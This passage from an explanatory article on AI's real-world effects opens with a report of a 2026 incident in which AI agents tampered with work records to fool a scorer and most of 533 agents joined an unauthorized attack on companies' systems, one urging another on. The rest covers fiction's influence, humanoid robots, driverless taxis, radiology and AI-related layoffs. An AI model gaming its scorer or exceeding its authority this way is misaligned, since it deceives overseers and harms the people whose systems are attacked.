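The agents didn't seem to hate anyone either. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". When they tampered with records of their work, they were usually trying to fool the scorer. These conclusions rest on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete, and the investigators had to rely on AI systems to read much of the record because it was so long.

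The lack of malice gave little protection. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack got going, more than 90% soon joined in, although agents recognized that it was outside their task and unethical. One wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure and paused, but another then posted "GO" and gave it six minutes.

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29, 1997, and immediately goes to war. Nobody has identified a comparable moment in July 2026. The agents gave themselves names and could tell themselves apart, but that doesn't show that they felt anything. Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage whether they did or not. The trouble built up gradually. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of them that month. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July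 didn't realize how much it mattered.

The agents did far less harm than Skynet, whose war kills three billion people. They compromised parts of two companies' systems and a customer's account at a third, and nobody has reported any injuries. They were also badly organized, with some blocking others' work and ignoring requests to stop.

A closer comparison would be students so desperate to pass an exam that they break into another school to find out how the examiners give marks. The film did get one important thing right: machines might do dangerous things that nobody told them to do. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for that reason. Someone who expects the danger to look like Skynet could easily dismiss the incident, since it involved no robots, hatred or deaths. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained soon afterward that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what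 it implied.

### What fiction does to expectations

A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, against 0.14% for the first, although its scenario required both an invasion and a suspension of relations. The story in *Terminator 2* has many more details than either scenario, including a time of day.

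Films also need characters with motives an audience can follow, so their machines tend to be angry, frightened or proud. And they need a fight the heroes have some chance of winning. We rarely imagine a disaster in which everyone dies suddenly, without a struggle, because it makes a poor plot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "good-story bias". The gradual loss of influence would make a poor plot too. Cameron has a similar complaint about his own genre. He says in /Film's *Why Avatar Director James Cameron Thinks His Atomic Bomb Movie Will Be* that science fiction makes nuclear apocalypse look survivable and even "fun".

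It is harder to show how much films change what people believe about AI. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a representative sample of the British public for *"Scary Robots"* (2019). A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. The researchers also presented eight common stories about AI's future, four hopeful and four gloomy, and only two caused more excitement than concern. Films seem to have influenced these answers, but the survey couldn't separate their effect from that of news reports or sensible worry.

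Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing this in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment about "killer robots". Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. That could mean that worried people choose such films. But the researchers also reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking for their views, and the reminder strengthened the link only among people who knew the films well. So films may well influence opinion, though mostly among their fans.

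Fiction can also make people examine a danger before it arrives. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. A week later, the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

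Reagan was right to ask rather than treat the film as the answer. A screenwriter decides what the machines in a film do, so the film isn't evidence of what real machines would do. But anyone can check Cameron's argument about weapons against missile flight times, command procedures and what officers do in exercises. The argument would be just as strong if it came from a retired missile officer who had never made a film. If we count *The Terminator* and its sequel as forecasts, we also have to count the sequel's prediction of war in 1997, which was wrong.

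## Are humanoid robots and driverless cars replacing people now?

Humanoid robots can now outrun people, but manufacturers ship most of them to laboratories, schools and stage shows. The few in factories and warehouses mostly move boxes or load parts, and they have displaced very few workers. Driverless taxis are further along and carry hundreds of thousands of paying passengers a week, though only in some cities. Ordinary industrial robots, the mechanical arms that weld and lift behind fences, have displaced far more people than either.

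### Why bodies lag behind software

Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* that a computer can fairly easily match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but engineers struggle to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, has held up better than most forecasts of its time. Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so we do both without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning is so recent that we find it hard. A programmer can't write down how she finds her keys at the bottom of a bag the way she can write down the rules of chess.

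At a robot sports event in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100 meters in 9.39 seconds, according to Human Resources Director's *How close are robots to replacing human workers?* (2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. But 21 of the 51 events imitated paid work, such as connecting cables and sorting packages, which is much harder than sprinting. A sprinting robot only has to deal with a flat track, while a robot connecting a cable has to find it, grip it and push it into a socket without knocking over anything nearby.

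Unlike driverless cars, humanoid robots have to handle objects. Rodney Brooks (2025) writes in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* that newcomers think robotics means specifying motions, when it means "deciding what forces to apply when". People judge those forces largely by touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment Brooks describes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long, although she could see normally and still feel the rest of her hand.

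Robots have nothing comparable to the human hand. The usual robot hand is still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. No one has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

Training data is scarce for the same reason. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody has a large archive of what hands feel while they work, so robotics companies make their own recordings. In one common method, a person steers a robot through a 10- to 30-second activity several hundred times, and a neural network learns to imitate it. At 20 seconds each, 300 repetitions take 100 minutes and teach the robot roughly one skill. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson estimates that robots trained this way are accurate to within one to three centimeters, which is precise enough to fold a towel but not to plug in a cable.

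Walking robots are also dangerous when they fall. People have springy tendons that store energy from one step to the next, but current humanoids are stiff and balance by using powerful motors to push energy into their legs. If the robot falls anyway, that energy can swing a metal limb into a bystander. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the mass and falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy. Brooks multiplies the energy by only 8, which is too low for a fall. He advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size humanoid while it walks.

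Humanoid robots have a human shape so that they can work in the same places as people. A factory can put a fence around them, as it does with mechanical arms, but that removes much of the benefit of the shape.

### Brooks and the companies he doubts

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which has put about 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He began building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and later sold thousands of humanoid-like robots to factories. But he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people and more cheaply in the coming decades.

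His rule of thumb is that after a robot first performs a task in a laboratory, engineers need at least ten years of steady improvement before it succeeds 99.9% of the time at low cost. Nobody has yet demonstrated real dexterity in a laboratory, so in September 2025 he put the first profitable use of even slightly dexterous humanoids more than ten years away. The rule comes from his own career, and other people's robots might improve faster. He also has a commercial interest, because his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, and some investors have asked why it wasn't building humanoids.

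Brooks adds that robots can't get cheaper the way computer chips did. Engineers could keep shrinking transistors, but a robot that lifts heavy boxes has to stay big and strong. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his guess that prices might fall by a factor of four. This argument about price seems the weakest part of his case. Humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 brought in an average of about $29,600 each, which is less than the cost of employing an American warehouse worker for a year. Many were small models that couldn't do warehouse work, but if a full-size robot could do the whole job, its price would be a minor obstacle.

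Companies are building humanoids because stairs, shelves and tools are designed for human bodies. Figure AI's chief executive says the alternative to one general humanoid is "millions of different types of robots", each with its own task. A single design would be easier to mass-produce, and customers wouldn't have to rebuild their factories. The human shape might also ease the shortage of training data. Figure plans to train its robots on video of people doing everyday things, because the robots' viewpoint and movements are much like a person's. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up.

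These companies' best argument is the success of language models. Brooks admits that he and most other researchers expected machines to need some experience of the physical world before they could use language well, but text alone was enough. A very large amount of video might likewise be enough to teach robots to use their hands. Brooks replies that writing already contains what a reader needs to understand it, whereas a video of a hand doesn't record the forces involved. This is a good reason to doubt that robots can learn dexterity from cameras alone, and he told a reader that this was all he was arguing against. Companies could add touch sensors, as some university laboratories have begun to do. If one of them then sold a dexterous humanoid at a profit in 2030, Brooks's prediction of the date would be wrong, even though his argument about cameras would still hold.

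The disagreement over safety may end sooner. A commenter on Brooks's essay gave a 24-month timeline, to around the fall of 2027, for a robot that can leave its enclosure and work safely beside people. The commenter evidently works for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit. Brooks told him not to expect it that soon.

Brooks expects plenty of "humanoids" within fifteen years, but he thinks they will have wheels, simple grippers and perhaps three arms, and that people will still call them humanoids. Some Chinese manufacturers already sell wheeled models under that name, which is one reason humanoids are hard to count.

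### Counting humanoids

The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports IDC's estimate that about 70% went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centers, where robots help produce training data for later robots. The remaining 30%, or about 7,500 machines, went into real-world work, up from about 16% of shipments in 2025.

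Not all of the 7,500 do jobs that people used to do. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), a Chinese account of the same IDC figures, mentions robots in factories, shops and tourism, and small household robots that teach children or keep people company. Counterpoint Research (2026), in its own count for the same six months, put 13% of shipments in manufacturing and 5% in warehousing and logistics, together roughly 4,000 robots.

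Smart Analytics Global, a third research firm, described a very different market, with fewer robots but over 70% of them in "industrial and commercial" use, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026).

| Count for January to June 2026 | Humanoids shipped | Share in work | Robots in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | About 30% | About 7,500 |
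| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | About 37% (services, manufacturing and warehousing) | About 8,100 |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | Over 70% ("industrial and commercial") | Over 13,400 |

The totals differ partly because the firms define "humanoid" differently. IDC includes machines of "semi-human form", according to *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026). A firm that leaves out wheeled robots or knee-high companion robots will count fewer. The firms also estimate individual manufacturers' sales differently. For AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, Smart Analytics Global estimates 8,400 robots, IDC over 8,600 and Counterpoint 9,700. Chinese industry groups report much higher totals. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes an industry report in which China alone shipped more humanoids than any of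 the three research firms counted worldwide.

Disagreements about how the robots are used are harder to explain. Smart Analytics Global says Unitree accounts for 31% of shipments, and that a meaningful portion of its robots are used for research, education and performances. If half of Unitree's robots are in industrial or commercial use, about four-fifths of other companies' robots would have to be too. Yet Counterpoint reports that AgiBot's small X2 model is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for entertainment.

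A likely explanation is that Smart Analytics Global sorts robots by who buys them, while the other two firms sort them by what they do. Under the first method, a business that rents out dancing robots counts as a commercial customer, and a car company that buys a robot for experiments counts as an industrial one. For questions about jobs, a robot's task matters more than its owner, so the estimates of 7,500 and 8,100 are more useful. It is reassuring that they are so close. All of these figures count shipments, so they may include robots sitting in storerooms.

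### Five million older robots

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) defines industrial robots as reprogrammable manipulators that move in three or more axes. Most are mechanical arms. The federation counted a record 5 million in use in 2025 and more than 600,000 installed in factories that year. That is about 300,000 installed every six months, some 75 times the number of humanoids that went into factories and warehouses in half a year, according to Counterpoint's figures.

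These arms have replaced workers. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American areas whose industries adopted many robots between 1990 and 2007 with areas whose industries adopted few. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots also reduced manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for the loss. German factories mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people.

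South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, about seven times the world average, and its unemployment rate is still low. So a country can install many robots without mass unemployment, although particular towns and trades may suffer. However, a mechanical arm does one job in one place. Humanoids matter despite their small numbers because a robot that could do any manual job might leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to take.

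### What humanoids do at work

Agility's humanoid robot Digit began commercial work in mid-2024 at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. By November 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) there, an average of about 200 a day. A person moving one every 20 seconds would need little more than an hour to move that many. Agility also reports that Digit moved about 25,000 totes for the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy. Employers pay about $500,000 to try the robot, enough to employ around ten warehouse workers for a year, so for now they are paying to learn about the technology rather than to save on wages.

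Figure's 02 model worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months. It loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, about three for each of the 30,000 cars it helped build. Figure says it ran for just over 1,250 hours, which is about 31 weeks of full-time work for one person. The company then retired the robots and reported that the forearm had been the part most likely to fail, which fits what Brooks says about hands. BMW calls humanoids a supplement to its existing automation and is now testing a different company's model in Leipzig.

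The 98% accuracy that Agility reports for Digit is well short of what a busy factory needs. If a robot packed 500 parts in an eight-hour shift, 98% accuracy would mean 10 failures. If a person had to fix each failure, someone overseeing ten such robots would have to step in about every five minutes. At 99.9%, the same person would have only five failures to fix in the whole shift. Most of the labor is saved in the last few percentage points, which Brooks's rule predicts will take the longest to achieve. A robot that detects its own mistakes and tries again could reach that level considerably sooner.

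Developers can also have a robot practice a task thousands of times in a computer simulation at little expense. But a simulation leaves out some of the worst problems, such as hands wearing out and robots hurting people when they fall.

Counterpoint describes groups of AgiBot robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car components, and expects more pilot projects to become large deployments in the second half of 2026. The research firm Gartner is much less hopeful, predicting that fewer than 20 companies will use humanoids in regular production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

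### Tesla's targets

Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California, in the last quarter of 2026. According to Sellers, Elon Musk told investors on October 21 that output would grow slowly at first and take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. He expected to start selling Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027.

Musk has missed similar targets before. In July 2024 he wrote that Tesla would be producing useful humanoids in low volume for its own factories in 2025 and, he hoped, in high volume for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he said the internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year. He doubted Tesla would reach exactly that number but was confident of several thousand. A year later he conceded that Optimus was still in research and development and wasn't doing significant work in Tesla's factories. Sales to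 other companies have slipped by at least a year since 2024.

Twenty thousand robots a week is about a million a year, more than IDC's forecast of about 750,000 for the whole world in 2030. Tesla knows how to mass-produce complicated machines, so it may eventually reach that rate. But the obstacle so far has been finding enough work that Optimus can do.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless cars avoid most of these problems. A car has to avoid objects, not handle them, so it doesn't need hands or a sense of touch, and it doesn't have to balance. Human drivers also produce huge amounts of useful data every day. Even so, companies have needed well over a decade of road tests to remove the driver in a limited number of places.

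Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator. It served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, a target that Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, expected it to meet. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week with about 3,000 cars, and it aimed to reach a million rides a week by the end of the year. Its Chinese rival, Baidu's Apollo Go, had reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. According to Brooks, Tesla's taxis still had an employee in a front seat or in a car following behind in mid-2026.

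Waymo estimates that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The comparison covers 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. The record is still too short to compare deaths, because average American drivers would be expected to cause only one or two over that distance, at the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles.

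Those miles cover some kinds of driving better than others. Brooks reports that Waymo pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and that its cars contributed to hours-long traffic jams in San Francisco on July 4.

Waymo's cars also depend on people, and Brooks describes three groups of them. Customer agents talk to passengers who report a problem. Remote assistants look through the car's cameras and give it instructions, for example to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers use an app to find jobs closing doors that passengers have left open. Brooks argues that this isn't the truly driverless taxi that companies once promised.

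He is right about the promise, but the remote help makes little difference to a taxi driver. The remote assistants advise the car but don't steer it. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of them were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Some work in the Philippines, so the few new jobs don't all go to the cities where drivers might lose theirs.

### Have driving jobs fallen?

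Driverless cars have not visibly reduced the number of American driving jobs, and at their present scale they could hardly have done so. If a full-time driver completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, 5,000 drivers could provide 400,000 rides a week, and 12,500 could provide a million. More than a million Americans drive for Uber or Lyft, many of them part-time, and about two million drive heavy trucks. Driverless trucks are even rarer than driverless taxis. Aurora, the first company to run heavy driverless trucks commercially on American highways, started in Texas in 2025 with only a handful.

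The effect in a single city could be much larger. The data firm YipitData estimated that by the spring of 2025, Waymo had overtaken Lyft in the part of San Francisco it served. Some of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, but many would have paid a human driver.

Job statistics may miss this loss because most Uber and Lyft drivers are independent contractors, who aren't laid off when driverless taxis take their passengers. Instead, they wait longer between rides and earn less per hour, until some quit. The earliest sign of displacement would therefore be a fall in hourly earnings in cities with driverless taxis, such as San Francisco and Phoenix, compared with similar cities without them.

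## Is AI taking over the work of professionals and office staff?

Office and professional work should be easier for AI to take over than driving, because contracts and X-rays are already computer files, while a driverless taxi has to cope with rain and cyclists. AI does a growing amount of this work, but by late 2026 few professions had shrunk because of it. The best evidence of harm concerns people in their early twenties looking for a first job in fields such as programming and customer service.

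### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning (the neural-network method behind current AI) would do better than radiologists within five years. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Both deadlines have now passed, so we can check his prediction.

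The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnosis of images from his advice, which also depended on what hospitals, insurers and patients would do. Gans found the argument compelling at the time, and he recalls that nobody on stage objected, including Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton.

The advice was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiologist jobs, and 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts the rise in pay since 2015 at 48%. Prices rose by a little over a third in that time, so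 the real gain was closer to a tenth.

A young doctor who ignored Hinton and started training in 2016 would have finished around 2022, in time for a severe shortage. The New Republic's writer, who works in the field, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### Can AI read the scans?

Hinton's technical prediction has held up much better. Knowable Magazine concludes that radiologists now have software that "matches or exceeds their performance". This is true only of particular tasks. As of 2025, most radiology models detected a single condition in a single kind of image, such as lung nodules in a chest CT scan. Their accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that was not in their training data.

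Good test results had misled hospitals before. In 1998 American regulators approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays doctors use to screen for breast cancer. By 2010 clinicians used it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from community clinics found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, stopped paying extra for it in 2018.

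A large Swedish trial is better evidence because it tested modern AI in a real screening program. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women, randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, AI first estimated the risk of cancer. Low- and medium-risk mammograms then went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, who could also see the software's findings (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

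Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The number of readings fell by 44%, from two per mammogram to about 1.1.

A doctor still looked at every mammogram in the trial, so it did not test AI working alone. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, compared AI alone with two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, reports that the AI found about 98 cancers for every 100 that the radiologists found, close enough to count as no worse. Hinton was therefore roughly right about mammograms, and within his ten years, but too early about medical images in general.

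Even where AI reads scans better than a doctor, the doctor may catch some of what it misses. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules and a radiologist who finds 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only 0.5% (5% of 10%). But in practice doctors tend to defer to the machine. In a 2004 trial, breast specialists who used the older software found barely half of the cancers, while a group without it found 68% in the same films. Many who used the software apparently assumed that a film without markings was clean.

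### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, supervise examinations and teach, and some perform procedures. A Works in Progress article cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of the article objected that the other 64% included meals, and procedures that many radiologists never perform, so a typical radiologist probably spends more than half of the working day on images. But even if the share is only 36%, hospitals could manage with about a third fewer radiologists if AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, so these other duties alone can't explain why the profession grew.

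American law and insurance make it difficult for software to read medical scans without a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid (the program for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Insurers fear that one faulty program could harm thousands of patients, and some malpractice policies don't cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed.

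These barriers have limits. IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, works without a doctor, and its maker covers a clinic's losses from the program's errors if the clinic has followed the instructions. The rules also don't set the number of doctors a hospital must employ, so a hospital could keep half of its radiologists and have each of them sign twice as many reports.

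Hospitals still need radiologists because demand for scans has kept growing. Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population was aging and scans had become cheaper and faster. Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Across the United States, the typical wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38, and doctors ordered more scans. Imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

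AI has also saved radiologists less time than its accuracy might suggest. Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow doctors down, because they have to check every finding it flags. Rad AI says its software, which drafts the conclusions of reports, saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. The profession has survived ten years of AI, but AI doesn't yet do most of the work.

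In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a reasonable defense of his prediction but not of his advice, because medical students train for a whole job, and he had told them it was about to disappear.

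### When faster work means fewer workers

When AI halves the time professionals spend on each case, employment falls only if demand less than doubles. Suppose a region needs 100,000 scans a year and each takes half an hour of a radiologist's time. That is 50,000 hours of work, enough for 25 radiologists at 2,000 hours each. If AI halves the time per scan, the same number of scans is enough work for only 12.5 radiologists. There would be work for 20 if demand grew by 60%, and for all 25 if it doubled.

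When AI speeds up only one part of a job, demand doesn't have to rise as much to keep everyone employed. If reading scans takes 36% of a radiologist's time and AI halves that, the total time per scan falls by 18%, and demand has to grow by only 22%. If reading takes 70%, demand has to grow by 54%. Demand actually grew by 25%, which would have been enough in the first case but not in the second.

Demand doesn't always respond to lower prices. A patient may have three scans instead of one if they are quick and cheap, but a household files one tax return a year however little it costs. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people once expected spreadsheets to wipe out accountants, but accountants moved into more complex advisory work instead. The clerks who did the routine calculations fared worse. NPR's *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that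 the United States had gained about 600,000 accountants since 1980 and lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerks. The overall gain in jobs didn't help clerks who couldn't become accountants.

People expected radiology to be the first job that AI would eliminate, and Gans concludes from its survival that other jobs should be safer than we feared. Radiology is good evidence about surgeons or airline pilots, but much weaker evidence about copywriters, because radiologists have unusual protection. A copywriter doesn't need a license, and no insurer requires a human to sign an advertisement. Works in Progress gives the example of content moderation, the removal of posts that break a platform's rules, where machines make 94% of the decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

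### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2024 or 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the layoffs attributed to AI equal about 0.3% of the usual total.

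The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. In May 2026 they blamed it for a record 38,579, about 40% of all the cuts they announced that month, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In October they blamed it for only 1,265.

Counts like these can be too high or too low. A company may blame AI because that sounds better to investors than falling sales. It may also cut staff to pay for AI, even if the AI can't do their work. Andy Challenger said in April that AI was replacing the money for those roles, whether or not it was replacing the jobs. But a company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave never announces a layoff, so it isn't counted. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, also complains that the bank hasn't shown how it counts.

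In June 2026, Goldman used a model to estimate that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. This is more than twice the average number of announced layoffs, but over a year it comes to less than 0.1% of American jobs. The bank also estimates that construction employment linked to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few will go to people such as laid-off graphic designers.

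National totals are too coarse to show an effect of this size. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* reports unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But payrolls shrank, while forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. AI might have contributed to the weak hiring, though employers attributed more of their 2026 job cuts to market and economic conditions than to AI.

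Comparisons between industries are more informative, and their results changed during 2026. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman had found no relationship across the whole economy between exposure to AI and what happened to workers. A year later, the bank found a statistically significant link: industries outside manufacturing that used more AI had weaker job growth and higher unemployment. The link may not be entirely due to AI, since software companies adopted AI early and had also hired too many people during the pandemic. In August, Goldman described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October, it saw them spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

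Most of the layoffs may still be to come. Goldman raised its estimate of the share of American workers AI could displace from 6 or 7%, the figure in *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), to about 9%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the bank also found that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found the same pattern in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020). Almost all losses of routine American jobs since the 1980s have happened in and around recessions. If AI follows this pattern, a low layoff count in a growing economy is only mildly reassuring.

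### The missing first jobs

A company can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone if it stops hiring beginners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suggests that AI in medical imaging "may be eliminating the way in" by absorbing the routine work on which beginners used to learn. This hasn't happened to radiologists, as American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. The evidence for this effect is stronger in other occupations.

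The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. It ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work.

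The study compared workers within the same company, so a business that had a bad year and stopped hiring altogether would not produce this result. It measured a gap in employment rather than the number of dismissals. If jobs for young people grew from 100 to 110 in occupations with little exposure to AI and fell from 100 to 96 in exposed ones, the gap would be about 13%, even though the exposed occupations lost only four jobs.

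Critics think factors other than AI may have caused much of the gap. It began in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and hardly any company had reorganized its work around AI. Interest rates had risen sharply that year, technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, and a change in American tax law had made software development more expensive. The Stanford researchers found the same pattern after excluding technology companies and computer jobs, which answers part of this objection. But higher interest rates could still have led an ordinary company to cut junior analysts before junior care workers, and comparing jobs within that company wouldn't rule this out.

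Other researchers found little effect in different data. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had after the internet arrived, and that the change had started before ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They could rule out an average effect of more than 1% on pay or hours.

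These results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish workers already had jobs, so a study of their pay could easily miss people who weren't hired. And people aged 22 to 25 are such a small part of the workforce that serious job losses among them barely change the national mix of occupations. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger looked at hiring directly in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), which covers 285,000 American companies. Companies that adopted AI came to employ fewer junior workers than similar companies that didn't, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more.

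The gap has also grown since the first study. In August 2026, according to Faisal, Brynjolfsson's laboratory estimated that employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Because the gap was still widening four years later, interest rates and pandemic hiring are a less convincing explanation for it. AI now looks like part of the cause, though nobody has measured how large a part. The loss is still far smaller than the one Dario Amodei warned of when he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

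Older workers are less likely to lose their jobs to AI, but those who do may find it harder to recover. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and over are affected most.

Employers who stop hiring beginners may regret it later. Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that nobody can safely hand a task to a machine without understanding the task well enough to notice mistakes. People mostly gain that understanding by doing the routine work themselves. A law firm that has AI write all its first drafts saves money this year, but in ten years it may have nobody who can tell a good draft from a bad one. Each firm has little reason to prevent this, because it can hope to hire experienced lawyers its rivals have trained.

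### What programmers produce with AI

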